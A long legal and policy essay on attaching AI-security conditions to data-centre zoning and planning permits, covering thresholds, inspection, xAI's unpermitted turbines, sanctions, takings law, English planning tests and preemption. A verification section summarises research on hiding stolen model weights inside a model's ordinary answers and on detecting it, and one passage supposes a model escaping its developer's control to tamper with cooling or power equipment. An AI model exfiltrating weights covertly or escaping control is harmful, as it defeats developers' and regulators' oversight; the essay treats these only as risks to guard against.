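A 100-megawatt threshold would miss a 25-megawatt site that could train a model covered by SB 53 in 11 weeks. Even a much lower threshold would leave a gap. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* reports that in December 2026 the county banned data centres of 10 megawatts or more from its unincorporated land. A site just below that limit could reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months, although a developer racing its rivals would be unlikely to train so slowly. At small sites, theft is a bigger concern than training, because a single server in an office can hold a copy of a frontier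 model's weights.

Like the grid rules for large loads, a power threshold covers cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud data centres. A spending threshold separates these from AI sites somewhat better, because AI chips are expensive. At Epoch AI's estimate of $29 billion per gigawatt, a $1 billion threshold would cover AI sites above about 34 megawatts, while an ordinary data centre would have to be considerably larger to cost as much. But the permit applicant may pay only for the building, while a tenant buys or rents the chips. The threshold would then have to include the tenant's spending as well as the landlord's, and the tenant might not arrive until years after the permit hearing.

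An authority could instead look at how much a developer spends on training a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. As better chips make training cheaper, the cost test excludes models that the operations test would still cover. A cheap model can still be dangerous, and a developer can dispute which costs count.

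Training compute is the most relevant measure for a permit condition on AI models, but only the developer can readily calculate it. The test in Executive Order 14141 was whether a site could produce a model near the state of the art, which is harder for a zoning officer to judge than a fixed number.

A permit would probably work best with two measures, the power of a site's AI chips and the computation used to train the models there. The operator of any site with more than, say, five megawatts of AI chips would have to state whether anyone there trains, stores or runs a model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. Only sites where the answer was yes would have to meet the security condition. A bank with a large server room would then fill in at most one form. The town could also require the form for small offices leased by known frontier developers, which would fall below any sensible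 power threshold.

### What an inspector can check

A local inspector can test the locks, read the visitor log and count the generators without knowing anything about AI. Counting racks gives the inspector a rough upper limit on how much computing the site can do.

Electricity bills also put an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. If the Blackwell chips in the example ran at full speed without waiting for data, they would use about 18.5 gigawatt-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. A site with the same chips that had used less electricity than that since it opened could not have trained a model requiring 10²⁶ operations in that number format, though faster, less precise arithmetic would use less electricity. A bill cannot prove that training happened, because a site that used far more electricity might have used all of it to answer customers' questions.

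Swings in a data centre's power demand are the clearest outward sign of a training run. But grid operators dislike these swings, and newer Nvidia systems can smooth them out. A data-centre operator that did so to satisfy its utility would also be hiding this sign of training.

Towns may be able to check what operators tell zoning offices by comparing it with the operators' answers to a planned federal survey. The US Energy Information Administration said in April 2026 that a mandatory national survey of data centres would follow its voluntary pilots, which covered 196 companies. According to Nixon Peabody (2026), the survey covers grid electricity, on-site generation, cooling efficiency, floor area and the specifications of the computing equipment.

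The remaining checks depend on records. Leases and cloud contracts show who uses the computers. The software that assigns jobs to chips logs how many chips each job used and for how long, and an auditor could add up those figures to estimate the computing used to train a model. The operator should pay for the audit, but the town should choose the auditor, because an auditor that depends on the operator for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The auditor would see only one site's logs, so if a training run used several sites, the developer would have to supply the other records.

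Researchers are looking for ways to check AI workloads without relying on a company's word. Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six approaches in a 2025 RAND paper on verifying international AI agreements. One uses security features built into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The paper concludes that governments could eventually combine them to check compliance without exposing companies' secrets, but that engineers had not yet built or stress-tested many of the tools.

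Local officials would find it hardest to detect a theft in which an attacker who controls a server hides small pieces of a model's weights in the model's ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a trusted computer recheck those answers for word choices the model would be unlikely to make. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this cut the amount an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, which would make the theft take more than 200 times as long. Frontier models are much larger than the one tested, and a developer would have to let somebody install the checker.

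In December 2025, Nvidia announced a simpler tool, an optional service that lets owners of its chips monitor the chips' power use, activity and location. A permit could require the operator to show these readings to the auditor. But the service depends on software that the owner installs, so it would be of little use against an owner determined to deceive the auditor.

For now, a county can check physical security itself and hire an auditor to examine records. It would have to leave technical verification of training to a national body, if one took it on.

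### xAI's turbines at Memphis and Southaven

xAI ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits, even though turbines should be much easier to monitor than AI models. Turbines are large and loud, and a camera on an aircraft can detect their exhaust.

xAI's Colossus data centre opened in Memphis in June 2024. That August, the *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) told the county health department that xAI had installed nearly 20 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts and had apparently not applied for any air permits. Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days. Fortune (2025) reported that a lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway.

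The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center complained in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that the county had ignored the continued use of turbines that the permit did not cover. The county's air pollution board upheld the permit six to one that December, according to the Tri-State Defender.

xAI then did much the same on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. The complaint in a lawsuit by the NAACP (2026) alleges that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. In July 2026, regulators' emails showed 59, about twice what xAI had admitted, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported. Gaffney,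 in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, put the regulators' July count at 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

The legal dispute was over whether xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi counted as a mobile source. The state's regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The judge found that the regulator had given xAI fair notice of its view, but held that the court did not have to follow that view and that the plant was not a mobile source.

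A developer could exploit a loose definition in an AI condition in the same way, for instance by calling a model an experiment or splitting a training run between two subsidiaries. A town can reduce that risk by basing the duty on what the computers do and requiring written notice before anyone relies on an exemption.

The authorities were reluctant to close a site that was already running, as with Greenidge's bitcoin plant in New York. In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). In both states, xAI started generating power before it obtained a permit.

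### Sanctions

Fines are the most familiar penalty, but most are tiny compared with a large data centre's income. Gaffney reports an estimate by the data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 300-megawatt site would earn about $8 million to $10 million a day. AI Now criticises Benton County, Arkansas, for setting a $1,000 fine for breaking its data-centre ordinance, an amount the site would earn in about ten seconds.

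State and federal fines are larger. Mississippi regulators alleged that SpaceXAI had broken water-permit rules at its Southaven data-centre facilities, and the fines could total $6.1M (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026). That is less than one day's income for the 300-megawatt site. The state sought penalties of $25,000 a day, and the company wanted a single settlement (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues*).

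The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation of the Clean Air Act. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. At Cleanview's rate, the 495 megawatts those turbines can generate would support at least four times that much income. A company could rationally pay even these fines to open sooner, so fines alone may not stop it from breaking a town's condition.

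A performance bond is easier to collect than a fine. The operator deposits money or provides a bank's promise to pay, and the town can draw on it after a breach. This money would go to the town, unlike the cover for accident victims. A bond works best for a duty that somebody else can perform. If the operator failed to arrange its yearly security audit, the town could use the bond to hire an assessor. A bond set far above any loss to the town would be harder to defend in court, because courts often refuse to enforce contractual sums they regard as punishment.

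Refusing an occupancy certificate costs the operator much more. The operator of the 300-megawatt site forgoes $8 million or more each day without one, while the town loses little. The permit must state clearly which duties the operator has to complete first, because a building official cannot normally add new grounds for refusal. This remedy suits physical precautions, such as access controls, that an assessor can examine before the chips arrive, but it does little to enforce duties that begin later, such as testing each new model.

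Cutting the power could stop work after a data centre opens. But in Texas the authority to do this is for grid emergencies, and a utility has much less control over a site that generates its own electricity, as Colossus 2 does. A permit could instead require the operator to reduce its computing load to a stated level until it corrected a serious breach. Meters, including one on the operator's own turbines, would show whether it had complied. However, the operator would choose which work to stop, and might keep training the model that worried the town while switching off something else.

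Revoking a permit is the most severe sanction and the hardest to use. The authority usually has to give notice, allow time for correction and hold a hearing first. For a frontier developer, the federal government may also object. In June 2026 the Justice Department tried to join the NAACP case on xAI's side and have it dismissed, arguing that shutting off the power for Colossus 2 would threaten national security. A Pentagon official testified that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models then capable of supporting national-security uses. The court refused to end the case, but few counties would want to risk a dispute with the Pentagon by revoking a permit over a missed audit.

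A town therefore needs penalties between a token fine and closure. It could charge a daily fine that rises with the site's power capacity, suspend permission to bring in new tenants, and revoke the permit only for repeated or deliberate breaches. Many towns would first need a change in state law, which often caps local fines.

### Phased approval and the Stratos project

Because a large campus takes years to build, an authority can also approve it one phase at a time and refuse the next phase if the operator has broken its promises.

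Utah's executive order of May 2026 does not require the Stratos developers to apply for new permits at every expansion, although The Next Web's *A 9-gigawatt data centre outraged a Utah community* reported that it does. *Establishing a Higher Bar for Data Center Development in Utah* (2026), from the governor's office, sets out eight principles for state agencies and does not mention Stratos or phases. Governor Spencer Cox had announced a phased approach separately, a few weeks earlier.

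One of the principles is to "lead on pro-human AI development in Utah". This is unusual because it brings the purpose of AI into a document that guides environmental permits, but the order does not say what an agency should do about it. Cox acknowledged that the order gave agencies no extra authority (Knox, 2026, *Cox orders ‘higher bar’ for data centers, says public input ‘absolutely matters’*). The order also does not bind the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), the independent state body that approved the project area.

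Stratos still needs several approvals. According to *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area*, from the Utah governor's office, the votes in April and May 2026 did not approve the full project, and state agencies must still decide on air emissions, water rights and discharges. The Daily Herald reports that the developer must also submit a master plan to a review committee and MIDA's board, then meet site-plan requirements before it can get a building permit. These approvals come in stages, but the water application filed in October covers more than a single phase, describing all 11 clusters of data-centre buildings and the entire 7.5-gigawatt power plant.

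A county could divide the 300-megawatt project into three 100-megawatt buildings and make the permits for the second and third depend on a clean security audit of the previous building. The developer would have a strong reason to comply while it was still expanding, but the county would lose this leverage once the third building opened. The first building alone could perform 10²⁶ operations in 19 days, so the security condition would have to apply from the start.

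### Vested rights

A town that waits too long to add a condition may be unable to impose it, because the doctrine of vested rights allows a developer that has gone far enough with a project to finish it under the old rules.

States disagree about how far a project must have progressed to be protected from new rules. Many require a valid permit and substantial spending or construction in good faith. California's supreme court applied this test strictly in *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), holding that a developer that had spent more than $2 million preparing land but had no building permit had to comply with a new coastal law. Utah protects developers much earlier, generally entitling them to approval under the rules in force when they submit a complete application.

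Box Elder County had no data-centre rules and had left much of its land unzoned when Stratos was proposed, so its commissioners had little power to block the project. The county's new ban leaves Stratos free to proceed, KSL reports. Commissioner Lee Perry, who lost a primary election partly because of the project, said he would have preferred such a law "years ago". Stratos also differs from an ordinary private development because MIDA controls the project area.

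Vested rights make it hard to add a project-specific duty after approval. The developer must still meet the conditions already in its permit, and vested rights usually don't block general health and safety rules on how businesses operate. England is stricter on planning authorities in one respect, because they usually have to pay compensation if they revoke or modify a permission.

This is a serious problem for AI, since a data centre may run for decades while its tenants replace their models every few months. The town can prepare by putting a review clause in the original permit, which might require the operator to follow each new edition of a named security standard within a year of publication. The developer's vested right would then include the duty to update. A clause that let the town add any safety rule it liked would be much easier to challenge and could deter lenders, who need to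 know what the project will cost.

Under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, authorities must reconsider a plant's permit within four years after the Commission publishes new conclusions on the best available techniques for the plant's main activity. A data-centre permit could require the same kind of review with a shorter deadline, since four years would be too slow for AI security.

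## How closely a condition must relate to the site

A court can strike down a safety duty that has too little to do with the land, even if the town wrote it into the original permit, named the right companies and set a sensible threshold. American and English judges test this connection differently but would often reach the same result. In both countries, a duty to report fires is fairly safe from legal challenge, while a duty to test AI models probably is not. It is harder to predict how courts would treat a duty to prevent the theft of model weights.

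### Land use and the land user

American towns have only the zoning power that state legislatures grant them by statute. The Land Use Law Center's *Land Use Primer* (2024) ranks zoning as perhaps the most important power over land that states grant localities. A town that exceeds its statutory power acts unlawfully, even if it has good reasons.

States differ in how broadly they read grants of power to local governments. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, follows Dillon's rule, under which a local government has only the powers the legislature expressly gave it and those that necessarily go with them. Many other states give cities home rule, a broader authority over local affairs.

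New York's courts treat zoning as "a power to regulate land use" and not as part of the police power, a government's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, according to a ruling quoted by New York Appellate Digest. A town had required a developer to sell its condominiums instead of leasing them, and the court let the developer argue that this regulated the owner and not the land.

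In *St. Onge v Donovan*, the leading New York case, Judge Alexander (1988) wrote for the state's highest court that a zoning restriction on a house in the town of Colonie was invalid because it depended on who occupied the house. In 1977 the zoning board had let the owners run a real estate office there, although the district was residential, but said that only they could do so. When other people agreed to buy the house and carry on the same kind of business, the town told them that the permission had been temporary. The court had said the same in *Dexter v Town Board*, a 1975 case about a supermarket site that only one named corporation could develop. *Dexter* cites decisions from New Hampshire and Maryland in support.

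The court decided a second dispute alongside *St. Onge*. The town of Fenton had let a man keep an unauthorised car repair shop on two conditions. He could have no more than two vehicles outside during working hours, not counting his employees', and he had to close another repair shop he owned in the town. The lower courts struck out both conditions, reasoning that the first regulated how he ran his business. The court restored the limit on vehicles because a yard full of cars could spoil a rural neighbourhood. It agreed with the lower courts that the town could not use a permit for one property to close a lawful business on another.

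According to the opinion, a zoning board may set conditions on fences, "safety devices", noise, smoke and other matters that affect the "health or safety of the surrounding area". It may not "regulate the details of the operation of an enterprise", as boards had tried to do with a private school and a wholesale florist. The limit on parked cars shows that a condition can interfere with a business if it protects the neighbours. A town could use that reasoning to defend requiring guards and access controls at a data centre. A rule on how a developer tests its models looks much more like the operating details that a board may not regulate.

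The rule on users also stops a town from tailoring conditions to a company's reputation. Gibbons Law Alert describes *Matter of Kempisty*, in which a New York court threw out a town's conditions after the town supervisor admitted they were based on the applicant's history of breaking the town code. A New York town that imposed harsher terms on xAI because of its turbines in Memphis would risk the same result. The sample security condition avoids this problem because it covers any room that holds frontier model weights, whoever rents it. A condition that required extra paperwork only from "known frontier developers" would be easier to challenge.

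These limits apply to zoning, but Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA and Contra Costa County regulated its refineries through health and safety ordinances based on the general police power. A city with home rule could try the same for AI security if no state or federal law overrode it.

### The exaction cases

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution adds a separate limit. It requires a government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. An official could avoid paying by refusing a permit until the owner gave the property up. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a planning commission that will not let a woman build on her vacant lot unless it can hold its annual holiday party in her backyard. To prevent such abuse, the Court has developed a test for exactions, which are demands for land or money in return for a development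 permit.

*Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) established that a condition needs an "essential nexus" with the government's land-use interest. A couple wanted to build a house by the sea, and the commission demanded that they let the public walk along their part of the beach. The commission said the house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court saw no connection, since a path for people already on the beach would not restore the view from the road.

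*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) limited how much a government can ask for. The owner of a plumbing supply store in Oregon wanted to enlarge it, and the city asked for land for flood control and a cycle path. Both demands had some link to the project, because new paving increases runoff and a bigger store attracts more traffic. But the city had not shown that its demands matched the size of those effects. The Court required "rough proportionality", which the government must establish by looking at the individual project.

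In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court voted five to four to extend the test from demands for land to demands for money. A Florida landowner wanted to build on wetlands, and the district suggested that he pay for improvements to public wetlands several miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit. The majority held that the test also applies when a government denies a permit because the owner refuses its condition.

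*Sheetz* dealt with fees that a legislature sets in advance. George Sheetz wanted to put a small prefabricated house on his land in California, and the county charged him $23,420 for the house's effect on traffic. The county took the figure from a schedule without working out how much traffic the house would cause. California's courts held that the test did not cover such fees, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It did not decide whether a county must justify such a fee project by project. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought the same standard applies regardless of how many properties a rule covers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by two colleagues, stressed that the Court had never prohibited reasonable formulas.

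The California Court of Appeal then upheld the traffic impact fee in July 2025. According to BBK's *Court of Appeal Upholds Traffic Impact Fee Post-Sheetz* (2025), a county can lawfully charge a fee to a whole class of projects, without a separate finding for each parcel, if it has credible data and a reasonable method.

If a county charged the 300-megawatt project $2 million a year to support AI safety research, the fee would probably fail under *Nollan*, because the research would not reduce any effect of the project on the county. Even if a court accepted the link, the county could not satisfy *Dolan*, because nobody has data on how much catastrophic risk each extra megawatt creates, whereas El Dorado County could count car trips. A charge for a new fire engine would be legally much safer if the county based it on the fuel and batteries at the site. Fees that only recover the cost of inspections,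 like those Contra Costa charges its plants, are safer still, because the Court said in *Koontz* that user fees are not takings.

### Duties that fall outside the exaction test

This test may not apply to the duties most useful for AI safety, because they give the government no land or money. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a concurring opinion in *Sheetz* that courts must first ask whether the same demand would be a taking if the government made it outside the permit process. States require companies to report accidents and drivers to buy insurance without compensating them. On that reasoning, a permit could require incident reports or liability insurance without having to satisfy *Nollan* and *Dolan*.

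An insurance requirement is more likely than a reporting requirement to count as an exaction. A developer could argue that a letter of credit costing $5 million a year is a monetary exaction, even though the money goes to a bank rather than the county. In *Koontz*, the district did not have to receive any money either, because the landowner could have hired the contractors himself. The county's best answer is that those contractors would have improved public land, whereas liability cover pays debts that the company itself would owe. A compulsory payment into a county fund for AI victims would be harder to defend, because the company would lose the money even if it never harmed anyone.

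State courts disagree about how far the test extends. In 2015 California's supreme court refused to apply it to a San José ordinance that made developers sell 15% of their new homes at affordable prices, because it considered the ordinance an ordinary restriction on the use of property. In 2004 Texas's supreme court applied the test to the town of Flower Mound, which had made a developer rebuild a public road in concrete, even though the developer had given up no land and paid the town nothing. The town had to compensate the developer. A data-centre company in Texas could cite that case against an expensive security condition. A town imposing such a condition would reply that the company was improving its own building, not a public road.

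An AI condition that requires a data centre to let assessors into the building could also raise a takings claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, but it made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a permit. An assessor's check of the locks on a server room should fall within that exception.

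A condition requiring disclosure may also affect property rights, because trade secrets can count as property. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes. A bare notice that an incident had occurred would reveal little of value, though the developer might still object on free-speech grounds.

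Where the exaction test does not apply, courts use the weaker review from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). A restriction that is reasonably necessary for a substantial public purpose is not a taking unless it removes too much of the property's value or frustrates the owner's investment-backed expectations. The 300-megawatt site would earn more in a day than the $5 million letter of credit costs in a year, so a takings claim would have little chance. Federal courts are similarly lenient when an owner challenges a land-use rule as arbitrary.

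State zoning law is therefore often the bigger obstacle to a safety condition. Judge Alexander's court struck out the order to close the second repair shop without needing to consider the Constitution.

### Newbury and the six policy tests

English planning statutes let an authority impose conditions "as they think fit", but the courts have read limits into those words. The leading case, *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment*, concerned two hangars that the authority had allowed to be used as warehouses on condition that they were removed after a set period. The House of Lords held the condition void because removing the hangars did not fairly and reasonably relate to the change of use. Under *Newbury*, a condition must also serve a planning purpose and must not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority would impose it.

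National policy has six tests, which cover some of the same ground: a condition should be necessary, relevant to planning, relevant to the development, enforceable, precise and reasonable. The UK government's *Draft National Planning Policy Framework* (2025) restates them and adds that authorities should not use conditions to require payments. A duty to pay into a fund would have to be in a planning obligation, the English equivalent of a development agreement.

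Regulations from 2010 set a separate statutory test for planning obligations. An authority may treat an obligation as a reason for granting permission only if it is necessary to make the development acceptable in planning terms, directly related to the development, and fairly and reasonably related to it in scale and kind. The second requirement resembles the *Nollan* test in American law, and the third resembles the *Dolan* test.

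English law allows conditions about occupiers more readily than New York law does. In a 1961 case, the House of Lords upheld a condition that only farm and forestry workers and their dependants could live in two green belt cottages, because the occupiers' work was closely enough linked to the use of the land.

### The turbine that promised a community fund

Lord Sales (2019), in *R v Resilient Energy Severndale Ltd and Forest of Dean District Council*, applied the *Newbury* tests to a developer's offer of community funding. The case is usually called *Wright v Forest of Dean*, after the local resident who brought it. A company proposed a single wind turbine on a Gloucestershire farm and promised 4% of the turnover to a community fund over 25 years. The council's planning officer first advised that the fund could not count in favour of the project, then changed position. The council approved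 the turbine and imposed a condition meant to secure the promised benefits.

The Supreme Court held that the community fund had no effect on how anyone used the land and was an attempt to buy permission. A local panel could have spent the money on any community project. The courts quashed the permission, although nobody doubted that such funds do good. One for a nearby turbine had helped pay for defibrillators, waterproof clothing for young people and a pub meal for a lunch club.

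The developer had argued, with the support of the minister responsible for planning, that what counts as a relevant planning consideration should change with government policy. Lord Sales rejected the argument because relevance is a question of law. Policy can still affect whether a relevant condition is reasonable. In 1974, for example, the courts rejected conditions that reserved new homes for people on a council's waiting list, whereas conditions requiring affordable housing are now common because national policy supports them. A ministerial statement in favour of AI safety could therefore make a condition on server-room security look more reasonable, but it could not make model testing a relevant planning consideration.

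*Wright* makes contracts less useful for AI safety in England than in the United States. The case does not forbid a frontier developer from promising a council that it will test its models, but the council could not lawfully give the promise any weight when deciding the application. If it did, any resident with standing could ask a court to quash the permission. In *St. Onge*, by contrast, the judges removed the unlawful term and left the permission in place. An English developer therefore has its own reason to keep generous but irrelevant promises out of its application.

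### Leaving other regulators to their work

England's 2025 draft planning framework also discourages planners from repeating or adding to controls that other regulatory regimes already impose, apart from some optional technical standards. Planners should assume that those regimes will work unless there is clear evidence that they will not. The government published the final framework on 17 August 2026, and Planning Portal's *Government publishes latest NPPF with new strategic sites policy* (2026) reports that the final version kept this policy word for word.

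Under government guidance, which Argyll and Bute Council repeats in a planning paper, a condition fails the test of necessity if it requires compliance with another regulatory regime. This would rule out one of the simplest AI conditions, a yearly certificate that the developer has filed every report the law requires. American towns have more freedom here because the exaction cases don't forbid conditions that repeat another law.

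A council could answer the objection about duplication by arguing that no regulator existed, but the condition would still have to concern the use of land. Writing AI safety into its local plan would do little to help. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *The revised NPPF*, decision-makers must give "very limited weight" to a local policy that is materially inconsistent with national policies on deciding applications. Edwin Coe's *The National Planning Policy Framework 2026* notes that the new framework also gives significant weight to data centres, so a council would struggle to justify refusing one over a risk that planning law barely recognises.

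### Verdicts on the three duties

| Duty | Zoning condition in a state that follows *St. Onge* | Planning condition in England |
|---|---|---|
| Report fires at the site | Valid | Probably valid as part of a fire-safety plan |
| Report theft of model weights | Probably valid for a break-in; probably invalid for copying over the internet | Arguable for a break-in; probably invalid for copying over the internet |
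| Test models for dangerous abilities | Probably invalid | Invalid |

Smoke from a battery-room fire threatens the neighbours, and the fire brigade has to deal with the fire. A duty to report fires is therefore the sort of safety measure that Judge Alexander's opinion allows. The exaction test probably does not apply to this duty, but the duty would pass the test anyway, because a short report is a small burden compared with the danger.

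In England the council would have to show why existing fire law was not enough. It would do best to approve a plan for the batteries and fuel, then require reports of any fire that showed the plan was not working. The final framework gives it some time to do this. UK ministers accepted in the *National Planning Policy Framework consultation government response* that an authority may need to delay a decision until it properly understands the effects on health and safety.

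Whether a condition requiring prompt notice of model-weight theft relates closely enough to the site depends on how the thief gets in. A break-in brings police to the building and may endanger staff and passers-by, so a town can treat prompt notice as a local safety measure. The town should record those reasons when it grants the permit and leave out arguments about biological weapons, which could lead a court to find that its real purpose was not local safety. English councils have some support for such a condition, since the UK government's *National Planning Policy Framework* has a chapter on "Pollution, public protection and security". They would still need to show that the permission would be unacceptable without the condition, and that no cyber-security law already required the report.

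If a thief in another country copies a model's weights, the theft does not affect the data centre's neighbourhood. A duty to report such a theft regulates how the tenant runs its computers, so it is hard to distinguish from the invalid conditions on the school and the florist. An American town could put the duty in a negotiated agreement instead. In England, that would help only if the council ignored the promise to report when it decided the application.

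A condition requiring model testing fails mainly because it concerns the product rather than the use of the land. The building would look, sound and draw power in the same way whether or not its tenant tested the models. A town might argue that training frontier models is itself a distinct use of land, and English law gives this argument some support. In a 2010 case about a fast-food outlet near a school, the council's lawyer conceded that the proposed use could be a planning consideration, and Lord Sales thought the concession clearly correct. By the same logic, a council may consider whether a building will hold an AI data centre or a furniture warehouse. But the children in that case went to school near the outlet, and a model could harm people anywhere.

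A court in a state with a broader zoning statute than New York's might be more willing to uphold a duty to test a model. The takings cases would probably not prevent this, because such a duty gives the government no property. The town would still need to persuade the court that testing served a zoning purpose.

### Are a model's dangers local?

The town's best argument is that a widespread disaster would harm its residents too. A model that helps someone release a pathogen could kill people in the host town. Zoning boards often consider unlikely accidents, and they take a chemical plant's poisonous cloud into account even though the wind might carry it into the next county. The data centre also creates some dangers specific to its site. Valuable model weights give thieves and saboteurs a reason to come to the building, and a model that escaped its developer's control could interfere with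 the cooling or power equipment around it.

A permit condition is supposed to deal with what a project does to its surroundings, but most of the danger from AI would be the same if the data centre were somewhere else. Moving a chemical plant a hundred miles away protects the people who lived beside it. If a model could help cause a pandemic, a resident of the host town faces the same risk whether the developer trains it next door or in another state.

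The numbers also weaken the town's case. In the earlier example, a data-centre company has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. If that harm fell evenly on the 340 million people in the United States, a host town of 20,000 would bear about $5.9 million of it, so its expected loss would be roughly $590 a year. The $1 million safeguard in that example would reduce the country's expected loss by $5 million a year, but the town's by less than $300. A court that compared the cost of the condition with its local benefit would find the two far out of proportion.

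The part of the argument about intruders and equipment still holds despite this reply, because those dangers would move away with the building. It supports requiring guards, access controls and protection for the computers that run the cooling system, but not a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen.

Legislatures can change what a permit authority may consider, and they have good reason to do so if every town must ignore a danger because it is not local, since no town will then deal with it. New York's environmental department could weigh Greenidge's contribution to global warming because the state's 2019 climate act required it to. Parliament amended the planning statute so that planners would consider effects on the use of the Welsh language. A state could likewise add the security of frontier AI to the purposes for which its towns may zone.

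## Higher laws that can override a condition

A legislature can narrow a town's zoning powers as well as widen them. Even a condition that relates closely to the site will fail if a valid state or federal law preempts it. Preemption can occur when the legislature expressly forbids the local rule, or when a court concludes that the legislature meant to regulate the whole subject itself. It can also occur when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the local rule would defeat the purpose of the higher one.

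### State laws that bind towns

State legislatures can usually overrule cities, even those with home rule. Colorado gives home-rule cities more power than most states do, letting their laws prevail over state law on purely local matters. Longmont relied on that power to ban fracking, but the state's supreme court struck down the ban in 2016, holding that fracking mattered to the whole state and that the ban conflicted with state rules. A city would struggle to present the testing of frontier models as a purely local matter, because harm from a frontier model could spread much further than harm from a gas well.

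West Virginia reduced local governments' powers over data centres and microgrids (small power networks that can run separately from the main grid) in 2025, as Resilience's *How local communities are challenging Big Tech data centers* (2026) notes. The law bars counties and cities from enforcing zoning, noise, lighting and other ordinances that limit state-certified projects. If the 300-megawatt project were certified there, the town could no longer enforce the sample security condition or its noise limit, and only the state could replace them.

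State officials can also deter a county without passing a law. Resilience reports that Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so the county would have had a weak case in court.

Texas cities can zone, but two state laws limit the AI safety conditions they could attach. A 2023 act stops them from regulating fields that certain state codes already occupy, including the insurance code, unless another statute authorises it. A developer could use that act to challenge a requirement to carry liability insurance. The state's AI law, in force since January 2026, overrides local rules on the use of AI systems. Lawyers could dispute whether training a model counts as using it, but a requirement to employ security guards should stand.

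Christian Britschgi, who covers housing and zoning for the libertarian magazine Reason, doubts that states will override local opposition to data centres. State legislatures have often done so for new homes, because they are more inclined than towns to support growth. Data centres have lost that advantage, as large majorities oppose having one in their community and governors who once welcomed the industry now restrict it. Britschgi writes that the industry still seems to have some support in Washington because of concern about winning an AI race. But he concludes that federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, is a better hope for data centres than preemption.

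New Hampshire's legislature defeated a bill similar to West Virginia's in May 2026, which supports the doubt that states will override local opposition. But Britschgi's argument is about whether companies can build data centres. A state could let towns restrict noise and water use while forbidding them to regulate AI, much as Wisconsin's legislature singled out insurance conditions in the law at issue in *Enbridge v. Dane County*. Residents who complain about noise at hearings may not notice that their town has lost its power over model weights.

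Congress used a narrow override of this kind in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Britschgi cites as a precedent. The Act lets towns make most decisions about where mobile-phone masts go, but they may not refuse a mast because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. A similar law for AI could let a town reject a data centre because of its noise, but not because of the dangers of a model that met a federal standard.

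### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify those laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment.

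The order asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". Noise limits and large-load tariffs easily fit within that exception. A condition on model testing is harder to classify because it would be part of a data-centre permit but would regulate AI. The administration would probably classify it by what it required, since otherwise a state could protect any AI law by moving it into the permit rules. The exception applies only to the proposed legislation, so it does not stop the task force from suing over a data-centre condition.

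An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A president can direct federal agencies, but preemption must be based on the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, wrote within days of the order that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law either.

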